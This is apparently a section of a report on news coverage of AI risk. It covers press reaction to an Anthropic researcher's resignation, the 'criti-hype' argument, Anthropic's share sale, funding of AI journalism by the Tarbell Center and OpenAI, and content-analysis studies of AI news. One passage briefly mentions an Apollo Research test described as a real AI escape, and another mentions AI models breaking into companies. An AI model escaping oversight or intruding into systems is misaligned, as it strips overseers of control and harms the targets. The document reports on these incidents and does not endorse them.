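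Forlini blames Coxon more than the reporters. She writes that his post was vague and offered no proof, such as emails, screenshots or examples of leaders disregarding a warning. She quotes Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who says that Coxon is "not blowing the whistle on either OpenAI or Anthropic" because he revealed nothing about them that wasn't public. This is a fair correction to the many stories that treated him as a whistleblower. Axios used the word in its headline, although Coxon said in the interview that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety.

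Forlini exaggerates when she writes that Coxon had no answer to what should be done. He suggested a pacing agreement between companies and a temporary ban on improving models, and he cited the Hugging Face attack as a specific warning. Readers may think a ban unwise or impossible, but it is still an answer, and reporters could have asked experts whether it would work.

The technology writer Karl Bode (2026) was much angrier with the press. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, he accuses it of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. He objects that the whole story rested on comments by chief executives and the impressions of a man who had been at Anthropic for four months. He mocks *The New York Times* for presenting the resignation as a "rebellion" that would "change everything".

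Bode is right that Coxon's time at Anthropic was short. The political scientist Ian Bremmer thought it was even shorter, and told Coxon he was surprised by such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Osterhout (2026) reproduces his reply in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*. But Coxon's main claim was about what people in the industry believe. He had worked in the industry for three years, and people senior to him agreed.

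Bode also attacks something Coxon did not write. Coxon's posts don't mention awareness or sentience, and they describe what AI systems "will soon be". An AI system could do harm without being conscious, as a computer virus does. Bode's case would be stronger if he had criticized only the missing evidence.

His strongest complaint is that the coverage left out pollution, damage to workers and artists, and companies that automate systems which already treat people badly. He links to a lawsuit over error-prone software that allegedly forced elderly patients out of rehabilitation. In The Intercept, Natasha Lennard also objected to the neglect of harms that AI is already causing. Reporters can interview the victims of those harms, and courts can hold companies responsible, so a story about them can end with an answer more easily than a story about extinction can.

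Bode writes from the left, but conservatives had similar suspicions. The Daily Wire (2026) complained that a "random guy" had appeared as an expert on nearly every television channel in one evening, and argued that only a few people gain from hysteria about AI.

### Fear as a sales pitch

The idea that critics can advertise what they criticise predates this story. Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. He observed that many critics accept promoters' claims that a technology will bring extraordinary change, but predict dangers instead of benefits.

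Social media was one of Vinsel's main examples. Social media companies told advertisers they could predict and steer what users do. Critics then warned that the companies could control people's minds, without first checking whether the advertising worked as well as the companies claimed. Vinsel thought academics also had a stake in this, since a technology that will transform the world justifies grants to study its ethics. He borrowed the phrase "wishful worries" from the historian David Brock for problems it would be nice to have, compared with the ones people actually face.

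Coxon's second post fits Vinsel's description well, because a salesman could use its phrase "revolutionize any field overnight" unchanged. In September 2026 Richard Seymour made the accusation directly in *Jacobin*, under the title "AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch".

The most careful version of this argument came from Michael Serazio, who studies media and advertising at Boston College. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) accepts that the risks may be real and does not accuse Coxon of lying. He argues that a warning can be both alarm and advertising, "intentional or not".

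Serazio reasons from the companies' finances. AI is extremely expensive, and their business model is still speculative. Investors will get their money back only if people adopt AI in nearly every part of their lives, which they will do only if they think it is extraordinarily good. A company worth a trillion dollars must therefore seem to sell something enormously powerful, and nothing seems more powerful than a machine that could end the human race. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," Serazio writes. He also points out that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed the 2023 letter asking for a pause.

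This version concerns a warning's effect on its audience, so it avoids the usual weakness of charges about motive, but it needs evidence of that effect. Serazio cites no customer who bought AI because it sounded dangerous and no investor who paid more for that reason. The investment that followed the 2023 letter also followed the release of ChatGPT, which could explain it.

Serazio's own research complicates his argument. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they promised efficiency and encouraged entrepreneurs. When AI companies pay for a message to the public, then, they choose a cheerful one. A defender of the argument could reply that the commercials are for consumers, while the warnings impress investors, who want to own the most powerful technology there is. The share sale offers some chance to examine that claim about investors.

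Vinsel's idea also depends on how much the promoters exaggerate. If a machine can't do what its makers promise, a critic who accepts the promise helps to sell it. But by September 2026 AI models had broken into real companies, and OpenAI had published a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Critics therefore had evidence for calling AI powerful, although the claim that it could cause extinction remained speculative.

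### What the warning cost

Coxon denied in advance that his warning was a marketing stunt, and reporters looked at what he had given up by leaving. He told Axios that Anthropic staff must stay six months before their shares vest, and that he left two months before his would have. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

Forlini concluded that this protects Coxon from the suspicion of getting rich while telling others not to. It does so only in part, because he still held shares in OpenAI, which he had just accused of irresponsibility, and he would gain if frightening people about AI raises the value of AI companies. He also gained a public reputation. Gizmodo reports that he was considering work as an independent commentator or for an auditing agency, and observes that he now had more choices than the week before. Even so, few people would give up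 shares in Anthropic just before a huge share sale for a job in commentary.

Anthropic's conduct doesn't look much like a planned campaign either. In its official statement to CBS, as paddo quotes it, the company tried to reassure people by citing "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Axios noted that some observers saw Hubinger's reply as fear marketing and others saw it as a communications disaster.

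Five days after the resignation, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The warning was already famous by then, so agreeing with it carried little risk. The day before, Amodei had published an essay in favour of pacing AI development, which he said "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon, by contrast, had raised the possibility of a ban. In paddo's view, Amodei accepted Coxon's diagnosis but meant to keep developing AI, and a comparison of the two texts supports this.

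Many people found it suspicious that Anthropic's staff believed such things and went on working. TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* sets the company's warnings beside its decision in February to abandon a voluntary safety commitment. But a researcher could sincerely believe in the danger and still stay, if they thought that rivals would build superintelligence anyway, with a 20% chance of disaster, and that a careful company in the lead could reduce this to 15%. Coxon objects that every company in a race can tell itself the same thing.

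Warnings have also worked against the AI companies. Sanders's bill would ban the product they are trying to build. On 12 November non-profit groups including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. *Claims Journal* reported that the suit cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. This connects the warnings directly to a possible loss, and nobody has yet shown such a connection to the supposed gains.

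The consequences don't settle what the motive was. Executives may not have foreseen a lawsuit, and they may have expected mild rules that would hurt their rivals more than them. But a company that only wanted to sound powerful could have boasted about mathematics without mentioning extinction.

### Anthropic's share sale

When Coxon resigned, Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Axios reported that the sale could value the company at $2 trillion. Benthall remarked that the public was once again hearing that the danger was especially urgent just as the AI companies were about to sell shares.

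Anthropic needed investors to expect it to grow very large. *Fortune*'s *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) describes the company's filing of 2 November. Third-quarter revenue had reached $17 billion, but quarter-on-quarter growth had slowed from about 144% to about 47%. Anthropic also disclosed commitments to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. A company with such obligations has a strong reason to want its product to seem world-changing.

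A warning about AI risk in a filing of this kind would be a legal precaution, so it would be poor evidence that the company sincerely believed it or was using it to promote itself. American law requires a company that sells shares to tell investors about serious risks, and shareholders can sue if it leaves one out. Lawyers write these passages to protect the company, and they would have found it hard to omit a danger that its head of alignment had just announced to millions of people.

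The timing is weak evidence too. Anthropic was already preparing the sale when Coxon posted, so his resignation didn't cause it. Amodei had given Axios his 25% figure a year earlier, and researchers at Anthropic had been warning about catastrophe since they founded the company. If people warn constantly, some warnings will come shortly before any event a critic chooses. The summer's break-ins are also a simpler explanation for the new urgency in September.

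The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic's warnings had become more frequent or more dramatic as the sale approached, compared with warnings from companies that were not selling shares. Critics have not made that comparison. It was also impossible to see how Coxon's posts affected the share price, because the public could not yet buy the shares.

Internal company messages may provide better evidence. Microsoft's reasons for investing in OpenAI in 2019 became much clearer five years later, when an antitrust case made an executive's email public. If the November lawsuit gets past its first hearings, the groups behind it will be able to demand internal messages, including any in which executives discussed the purpose of their warnings.

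## Who pays for reporting on AI

Donors and newsrooms often disclose payments to journalists, so these are easier to examine than what Anthropic's executives hoped to gain from their warnings, which critics can only guess at. Such payments are also the most literal form of seeding. Foundations worried about AI pay the salaries of reporters who cover it. OpenAI funds newsrooms' AI projects and, in four American cities, the newsrooms themselves.

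### Reporters on Tarbell's payroll

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit founded in 2022, pays reporters in other organisations' newsrooms. It shares its name with Ida Tarbell, whose reporting helped break up the Standard Oil company.

The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page describes a one-year programme. Fellows spend the first three months on a full-time remote course in AI and journalism, with guest lectures and graded assignments, which ends with a week together at a summit. From September to May they work as reporters in a host newsroom, which may keep them for another year. Hosts have included *TIME*, CBS News and *MIT Technology Review*. Fellows earn between $75,000 and $120,000, depending on experience and city, and senior fellows up to $135,000. The stipend was once $50,000.

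Manifund lists Tarbell's donors in Trace, its database of AI safety grants. In early November 2026, Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* put the centre's total income since 2022 at $25,993,457.

| Funder | Amount | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 1% |
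| Seven other people or couples | $39,193 | under 1% |

Coefficient Giving used to be called Open Philanthropy, which Politico had linked to the fellows in Congress. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, and so was Tallinn. The EA Infrastructure Fund supports effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. Many effective altruists think AI could cause a catastrophe.

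Tarbell responds to suspicions about these donors with editorial firewalls, rules meant to keep funders from influencing what reporters write. Cillian Crosson, the centre's executive director, describes one between the donors and Tarbell and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms. The centre also names everyone who gives more than $10,000 and asks its partner newsrooms to disclose its support (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*).

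These rules apply once a fellow starts work, but Tarbell has a good deal of influence before then. It tests and interviews applicants before any newsroom meets them, designs their course and invites the speakers. Tarbell says it chooses people for their journalism and their understanding of AI, whatever their ideology. Even so, after three months on the course, a fellow may well have absorbed its ideas about which questions matter.

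The training may also improve the reporting. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, the organisation whose test Geoffrey Hinton described in 2025 as a real escape. In a review on Manifund, Hobbhahn wrote that Tarbell's journalists had read his papers before interviewing him, asked critical questions and made far fewer factual errors than the average journalist he had dealt with. His account is useful evidence against the charge of shallowness because he knew what the papers said. But he wrote the review to recommend a $10,000 donation to Tarbell, which employs people who report on his work.

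### The dispute over NBC's story

In October 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI had sent several of them subpoenas (legal demands for documents) during its court fight with Elon Musk.

OpenAI complained privately to NBC. Tani writes that the company objected to who had paid for the reporting, not to the reporting itself. The story's author was a Tarbell fellow, and the Future of Life Institute was one of Tarbell's donors. NBC responded by quietly adding a disclosure to the article.

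OpenAI was right to want a disclosure, because readers should know when an organisation that complains of bullying in a news story has helped fund the reporter's employer. But the institute has provided only about 0.6% of Tarbell's income to date, and nobody has produced evidence that it asked for the story. The funding is also irrelevant to whether OpenAI sent the subpoenas. OpenAI declined to comment when Semafor asked about its complaint.

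The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* attacked the fellowship more broadly around the time Semafor began asking questions. It reviewed what the 2025 fellows had published, found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects, and argued that many of their angles were popular with effective altruists.

The examples hardly support this. They include deepfakes, biased models, cheating, data centres' electricity use and chatbots that encourage self-harm. Most reporters who cover AI write about such subjects, few of which have much to do with human extinction. The newspaper didn't count how often the fellows' colleagues wrote about them, so its review can't show that the donors' money made any difference. The newspaper also acknowledged some positive stories. The fellow at the *South China Morning Post* reported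 that AI had made a Chinese company's research more efficient, and a few days later covered a study on the harm that flattering chatbots may do to mental health.

The *Examiner*'s stronger point was about NBC's budget. NBC announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after it took on a fellow whose salary it didn't have to pay. Tarbell can affect coverage in a newsroom like that without ever suggesting a story. If editors cut reporters on other subjects while a donor pays for one on AI, readers will get more news about AI. The number of fellows also grew, from 7 in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

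Crosson told the *Examiner* that the fellows and their host newsrooms had "complete autonomy". He told Semafor it was "telling" that OpenAI attacked the reporting without addressing its findings. Naina Bajekal, who handles communications at Coefficient Giving, said the foundation had "no involvement in coverage decisions". She was previously executive editor of *TIME*, which has had four Tarbell fellows. An expert on media ethics declined to give Tani an independent opinion because of ties to one of the organisations in the dispute.

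Tani credits the fellows with real scoops and notes that some of their stories were positive about AI or critical of Anthropic. He still thinks editors should hesitate to host journalists paid by an organisation with a point of view. Semafor itself had hosted a fellow, but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

In September 2026, nine days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, the *Examiner* returned to the subject with *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), which emphasised the donors' commercial ties to Anthropic. These ties are fair to report, since Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in the company. They explain the donations less convincingly, because both men were funding work on AI risk before Anthropic existed, and a donor who wanted to promote one company would be unlikely to choose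 reporters who are free to criticise it.

### Ten million dollars for newsrooms

Tarbell used to support mainly individual journalists. Its grants for reporting projects ranged from $1,000 to $20,000 and totalled about $400,000 over four years. In October 2026 it announced a fund for newsrooms and programmes, and it plans to give out at least $10 million by the end of 2027, mostly in grants of $50,000 to $500,000. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, first reported the fund and described Tarbell as "close to the AI safety movement".

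*Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly video podcast that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make in partnership with NPR, received a $480,000 grant, which was larger than all the earlier grants put together. NPR's Power and Influence team received another $250,000 to cover AI's connections with politics and money.

*Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists the subjects Tarbell wants to support. Some invite scrutiny of companies, such as lobbying, campaign finance and incidents involving AI. Others are more neutral, including AI in China, the labour market and AI's "transformative potential". The newsrooms make all editorial decisions, but a newsroom that wants the money will naturally propose something on the list, so a donor can shape what reporters investigate even without reviewing their drafts.

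Newton also writes Platformer, where he told readers that his fiancé worked at Anthropic. His new show covers Anthropic and its competitors, and it receives money from Tarbell, a centre funded mainly by the foundation of an early Anthropic investor. Neither fact shows bias, but listeners ought to hear about both. Roose told Semafor that Newton had worked with Tarbell before, through Platformer, and that Tarbell had not interfered.

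A grant of this size may also be harder to give up than a fellow. A newsroom loses one reporter when a fellowship ends, but a new programme may have to close if it loses its first large funder. Its makers therefore have more reason to worry about what the funder thinks of them.

Tarbell also runs its own newsletter, Transformer. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as the newsletter's main funder and promises independence from all funders. But Crosson's second firewall can't protect Transformer the way it protects NPR, because Tarbell is the publisher.

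### OpenAI's money

OpenAI, a company that journalists have to cover, is the largest corporate supporter of American journalism. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, calculates that the company has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years. That is many times what Microsoft and Google have given, and about as much as Tarbell has received from all its donors. The figure leaves out several large one-off gifts. According to Tofel, Anthropic has not begun to fund newsrooms in this way.

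Much of OpenAI's funding for journalism goes through two non-profits. One is the American Journalism Project, which supports local news. In 2023 OpenAI gave it $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits for OpenAI's products. The project passed money on to 31 of the more than 50 newsrooms it supports. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* reports a second grant of $5 million in cash and $3 million in credits over two years.

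The other is the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, which pays for AI specialists at newspapers such as *The Philadelphia Inquirer*. *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised the programme another $10 million in September 2026, half of it in credits. *The Seattle Times* takes part in the Lenfest programme and is also one of Tarbell's partner newsrooms, so it has ties to both sides of the argument about AI.

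Most of OpenAI's grants don't pay anyone to write about AI. Newsrooms have used them to build tools for translation, data analysis and messages to donors. This is less direct than Tarbell's funding of AI coverage, but OpenAI may still benefit. Tofel believes the company almost certainly regards the grants internally as marketing and public relations. The grants encourage newsrooms to adopt its products, and they might soften demands for regulation or taxes. Tom Rubin, who runs content deals at OpenAI, told Axios that the partnerships are "consistent with our mission" and show that the technology can benefit society.

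Tofel used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica. He discloses that the American Journalism Project and Lenfest are occasional clients of his, so he risked losing business by writing critically about their biggest corporate donor. He doesn't tell newsrooms to refuse the money, but he advises those that accept it to spend more on investigating AI companies and to expect the funding to stop one day, as Facebook's support for news did.

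Grut (2026), in *Journalism escapes the AI subsidy trap*, applies a stricter test, an old Norwegian publisher's rule that an independent newspaper is one that can pay its own bills. He concludes that a newsroom isn't fully independent if an AI company pays or subsidises its AI bills. His main worry is that a newsroom that has built its daily work on one company's cheap tools will find it hard to leave when the discounts end, and will then be reporting on a supplier it can't do without. He recommends that newsrooms run open models on their own computers.

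People who have taken part are less worried. Ben Werdmuller, a former technology director at ProPublica, hired two specialists through the Lenfest programme. Werdmuller (2026) writes in *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding* that he never felt any need to relax the newsroom's "extremely careful approach" to AI. He describes himself as "very far from being an AI fanboy", which makes his account more persuasive. But he is describing how ProPublica used AI, not how it reported on OpenAI, which is where one would look for bias.

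In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to fund four new Axios local newsrooms for three years, in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. According to Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, this was the first time OpenAI had funded newsrooms directly. Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, had earlier mocked media companies for "begging OpenAI and Google for money". He called OpenAI's contribution "significant" but wouldn't give the amount. Columbia Journalism Review's *Axios wants to save local news with AI* quotes his reasoning that you say yes if the payment seems "a fair transaction price".

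Axios ended its story about OpenAI's local news grant with a note about the deal. In September 2026, it also covered Coxon's accusations against OpenAI at length. The deal didn't stop Axios from covering a story that embarrassed OpenAI, but this is a weak test because everyone else was running the story too.

Some newsrooms have a financial reason to be hard on OpenAI. *The New York Times* and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital are suing it for copyright infringement, so their reporters cover a company from which their employers hope to win damages. Other publishers earn money by licensing their archives to OpenAI.

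People in the industry also pay to reach the public directly. In November 2025 CNBC reported that Build American AI, a group with ties to the political fund Leading the Future, would spend $10 million on advertisements for a national AI law that would override state laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz back Leading the Future. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports regulation. Tofel writes that OpenAI spent about as much on one congressional primary in Manhattan in 2026 as it had given newsrooms through Lenfest. He may be counting spending by Leading the Future, whose money came from OpenAI's president and other donors, not the company.

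### A columnist and an Anthropic shareholder

Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, funds journalists and also owns part of Anthropic. In 2024 it bought just under 50,000 Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The shares cost $1.5 million, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. Omidyar Network (2024) said that investors who shared Anthropic's aims might help keep the company committed to safety.

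In January 2026, Omidyar Network (2026) named nine freelance journalists it would support for six months of reporting on technology. One was Jasmine Sun, the writer who insisted that Dario Amodei believes his own warning about jobs. The call for applications, *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)*, offered $8,000 a month and $2,000 for travel, or $50,000 in total.

On 17 November *The New York Times* announced that Sun would write for its opinion section, including in a weekly newsletter on AI. The next day Anthropic priced its shares for their first public sale, and the *Times* published an article by Sun about what the company's employees believe. The financial blog ZeroHedge complained that the article didn't mention the residency. A Chinese news story, 凤凰网's *纽约时报AI专栏作者被曝接受Anthropic投资方资助* (2026), repeats the complaint and values Omidyar Network's stake at more than $55 million when trading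 began.

Omidyar Network replied that its resident reporters have full editorial control, as it had said when it announced them. Crosson responded because Tarbell had also supported Sun. He said Tarbell had paid for an article about data centres in August, which disclosed the funding, but for nothing in the *Times*. ZeroHedge's story contained no reply from the newspaper, and 凤凰网 found no direct evidence that an investor had interfered.

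Omidyar Network's announcements confirm the residency and the shares, but the complaint about the missing disclosure relies on ZeroHedge. If the complaint is accurate, the *Times* made a mistake, because people deciding that day whether to buy shares in Anthropic had a particular reason to want the disclosure. The claim that the money affected what Sun wrote would need much stronger evidence. Omidyar Network chose her ten months before the article appeared, as part of a group it asked to scrutinise the power of AI companies.

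### Does the money change the coverage?

Firewalls between donors and reporters are normal in non-profit journalism. Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy* uses standard wording from the Institute for Nonprofit News, under which a newsroom keeps full authority over its content and gives donors no right to review it. The American Journalism Project's *Gift Acceptance Policy* requires its donors, and therefore OpenAI, to accept the independence of the newsrooms the project supports.

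Rules about disclosure are less consistent. The Columbia Journalism Review cites a survey by the research organisation NORC in which 68% of 293 non-profit news organisations had a written policy on disclosing who funds them. Of 138 for-profit newsrooms that had accepted grants, 72% had no such policy. NBC is a for-profit company, so its late disclosure was fairly typical. Tofel adds that naming only the organisation that passed the money on isn't enough. Few readers of the NBC story could have guessed from the name "Tarbell" that one of the story's subjects was a donor.

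Even when a firewall stops a donor from giving orders, an editor may hold back to avoid offending the donor. Tofel has often seen editors stand up to funders, but warns that the temptation "not to bite the hand" grows with the size of the gift. Donors also decide which subjects receive money. The media researchers Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright interviewed journalists and foundation staff for a 2019 study. They found that foundations didn't try to influence content directly, but that their money moved journalists towards longer stories on neglected subjects, which the foundations hoped would have an impact. AI now gets plenty of coverage, but long investigations of AI companies are still expensive.

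Comparing articles that a donor paid for with similar ones that no donor paid for would give better evidence. A researcher could match each article by a Tarbell fellow with one about AI by a colleague in the same newsroom that month. People who didn't know which articles a donor had paid for would then record each article's subject and tone, whom it quoted and which companies it criticised. The *Examiner* looked only at the fellows' articles, and neither OpenAI nor Tarbell answered its review with such a comparison.

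A difference between the fellows' coverage and their colleagues' could have several causes. Suppose 40% of the fellows' articles were about safety and only 20% of their colleagues'. Tarbell's course might be the reason, but editors may give the fellows that subject, or people who already worry about AI may be more likely to apply. Comparing how fellows and colleagues covered the same event, such as the release of a new model, would help. Researchers could also follow applicants who narrowly missed a place, since they wanted the same job and presumably had similar interests. The first round of the $10 million fund closes on 11 December 2026, so researchers can still record how the applicants cover AI before they receive any money.

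OpenAI's grants would allow a similar test, because the American Journalism Project passed its first gift on to only some of its newsrooms. Those that received money and those that didn't could differ in how they write about OpenAI and in how often. Coding stories for tone would miss those that a grateful editor never assigned, so a researcher would have to start from a list of events that most newsrooms covered, such as a local data centre or a lawsuit against the company, and count the newsrooms in each group that left them out.

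## What studies of thousands of articles found

Testing whether donors' money changes AI coverage would require a content analysis, in which researchers code a sample of texts by fixed rules and count what they contain. Researchers have already analyzed many thousands of articles about AI this way for other purposes, and their results show how typical the famous cases are. Those cases may well be untypical, since people remember startling stories best.

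### Coding one headline

Researchers choose the outlets, the dates and the search words. They then write a codebook, which is a list of questions with rules for answering them, and train coders to apply it the same way to every text.

In October 2022 *The New York Times* ran the headline "Generative A.I. Is Here. Who Should Control It?" Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, give it as an example of a headline whose tone is ambiguous even to a human reader. A simple codebook might produce these answers:

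| Question | Answer | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the tone positive, negative or neutral? | Neutral | It mentions no benefit and no harm |
| Is AI the subject of a sentence? | Yes | "Generative A.I. Is Here" |
| Does it name a person, place or organisation? | No | |
| Does it mention loss of human control? | Unclear | "Control" could refer to regulation or to a machine escaping |

Answering the last question requires a stricter rule, one that counts a headline as alarming only if it suggests that AI might act against people's wishes. Under that rule, the answer is no. A looser rule would count the same headline as alarming.

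To check the rules, two or more coders label the same texts separately, and the researchers calculate how much better they agree than chance would predict. One common formula is:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders sort 100 headlines into positive, negative and neutral, and agree on 80. If they had guessed at random, they would have agreed on about 33. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33), or about 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Coders who understand the rules in the same way can reach a high kappa even if the rules measure the wrong thing.

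A study's search terms can largely determine its result. Frost and Carter (2020), in *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI*, looked at 136 articles about AI that screens for or diagnoses disease. They found that 131 presented it as social progress and that reporters rarely mentioned ethical, legal or social implications. Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević (2020), in *AI in the headlines*, searched for articles in which a term for AI appeared close to a word such as "ethics" or "moral". All but two of the 254 articles in their sample raised an ethical issue. Both results can be right, but neither shows how often AI coverage in general deals with ethics.

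The dates a study covers also matter. Sanguinetti and Palomo found 273 headlines about AI in ten newspapers from the six months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT and 1,409 from the six months after, so an average over the whole year would mostly describe coverage after the launch.

### How alarming the coverage is

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) studied AI coverage in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022, the year before ChatGPT. AI was a central topic in 208 articles, and three graduate students coded each one on 40 points.

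Benefits were more prominent than costs in 46% of the articles, and costs were more prominent in 37%. The researchers call the coverage cautious, meaning that it seldom made grand promises. It wasn't especially fearful. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and only five mentioned massive job losses. The most common complaint, in 53% of the articles, was that AI had technical limits or didn't work well enough.

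The three newspapers differed a great deal:

| Newspaper | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Wall Street Journal* | 100 | 58% | 27% |
| *The New York Times* | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| *The Washington Post* | 48 | 29% | 50% |

The overall lead for benefits comes from *The Wall Street Journal*, which supplied nearly half of the articles. If each newspaper counted equally, about 42% of the coverage would be mainly about benefits and 40% mainly about costs. AI coverage would look cheerful in a study that sampled only business newspapers, but worried in one that sampled only *The Washington Post*.

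Vicsek and colleagues found that articles dealing only with the present more often stressed costs, while four of the five that dealt mainly with the future stressed benefits.

Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos collected 42,853 English-language articles published by news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024 for *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to pick out the articles that reported harm, summarise each harm and put it in a category. Two of the researchers first labelled 1,060 of the summaries by hand to develop the categories and test the model.

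GPT-4o found negative effects in 16,312 articles. About half of these (50.6%) mentioned societal risks, mainly job losses and other economic harms, and the use of AI to deceive people, especially in politics. A third (32.9%) mentioned legal risks and risks to people's rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Existential risks, which included both extinction and loss of control over AI, appeared in only 7.24%. Environmental risks were the least common of the six categories, at 1.86%.

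The 7.24% is a share of the articles that reported some harm, and amounts to less than 3% of all the AI articles in the collection. The exact figures are uncertain, because GPT-4o put about 15% of the test summaries in a plainly wrong category. The researchers also couldn't retrieve about three quarters of the articles they had selected, often because of paywalls. But errors of this size are unlikely to explain the gap between 51% and 7%.

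Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos also examined six of the countries more closely. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared 12,385 articles that reported harm, from outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 45% of the South African articles but only 25% of the Israeli ones. Coverage of people who misuse AI, for example for disinformation or cyberattacks, was least common in American outlets (31%) and most common in Australian ones (39%).

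The researchers also compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. Misuse appeared in 43% of articles from right-wing outlets and 36% of those from left-wing outlets. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 26% of right-wing outlets' articles and 37% of left-wing outlets' articles. The right-wing figures are less reliable because they come from fewer than 500 articles.

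Left-wing and right-wing outlets also meant different things by the same risk. Both often wrote about discrimination, but right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour, while left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. Both also wrote about unsafe AI systems, but left-wing outlets stressed unreliable ones, such as a chatbot whose guardrails users can easily break. In the coverage from 2022 to 2024, extinction and loss of control came up mainly on the right, even though politicians on the left such as Bernie Sanders have taken up the risk of extinction.

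Sanguinetti and Palomo think sorting coverage into positive and negative misses the main problem, because an enthusiastic story can distort AI as badly as a gloomy one. They tried to measure "AI anxiety", the uneasy sense that AI is an alien force that acts by itself and that nobody made. Their index combines nine features of a headline. The score rises if AI is the subject of the sentence or does something people normally do, or if the headline refers to the future or mentions a danger such as machines escaping control. It falls if the headline names a real person, place or organisation. They used principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds which features tend to vary together, to reduce the nine features to three scores. They then added these up and converted the total to a scale from 0 to 10.

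They applied the index to 1,682 headlines from June 2022 to May 2023, taken from one national and one regional newspaper in each of five countries: Britain, Spain, France, Germany and the United States. After ChatGPT appeared, average anxiety rose by 10.59% overall, falling by 6.82% in the national newspapers and rising by 61.41% in the regional ones. Positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones, though by less than before.

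Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that newsrooms with little experience of AI suddenly had to write about it. The *Manchester Evening News*, which had the highest score, published 27 times as many AI headlines after the launch as before. *La Voz de Galicia*, a regional Spanish newspaper that had covered AI steadily and often wrote about local people, had the lowest score.

The explanation is plausible, but the index is rough. It scored 0.587 on a measure of how well its features fit together, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Some regional newspapers also had so few headlines before the launch that a handful of unusual ones could change the result.

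*The Many Morals of AI* (2026), which infers the lesson that each story is meant to teach, found that North American news about AI is more cautionary than AI news elsewhere. This pattern goes together with a broader negative bias in North American news, which may partly explain it. Governments also influence coverage. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, describes a study of Chinese state-aligned media that found plenty of national pride and almost no mention of risk.

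### Why the results seem to disagree

These researchers variously describe AI coverage as cautious, full of references to societal risks, and increasingly anxious. They can all be right because they counted different things.

Suppose *The Wall Street Journal* runs an article headlined "Will AI Take Your Job?" The article praises a bank's new chatbot and mentions near the end that some tellers may lose their jobs. Vicsek and colleagues would probably code it as mainly about benefits. Allaham and colleagues would count it as reporting an economic harm, because they recorded every harm, however brief the mention. Sanguinetti and Palomo, who looked only at headlines, would give it a high anxiety score because the headline has AI as its subject, refers to the future and names nobody.

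The studies also cover different periods. Vicsek and colleagues chose a quiet year in which many reporters thought AI had disappointed. The other samples cover the launch of ChatGPT, the pause letter of March 2023, or both.

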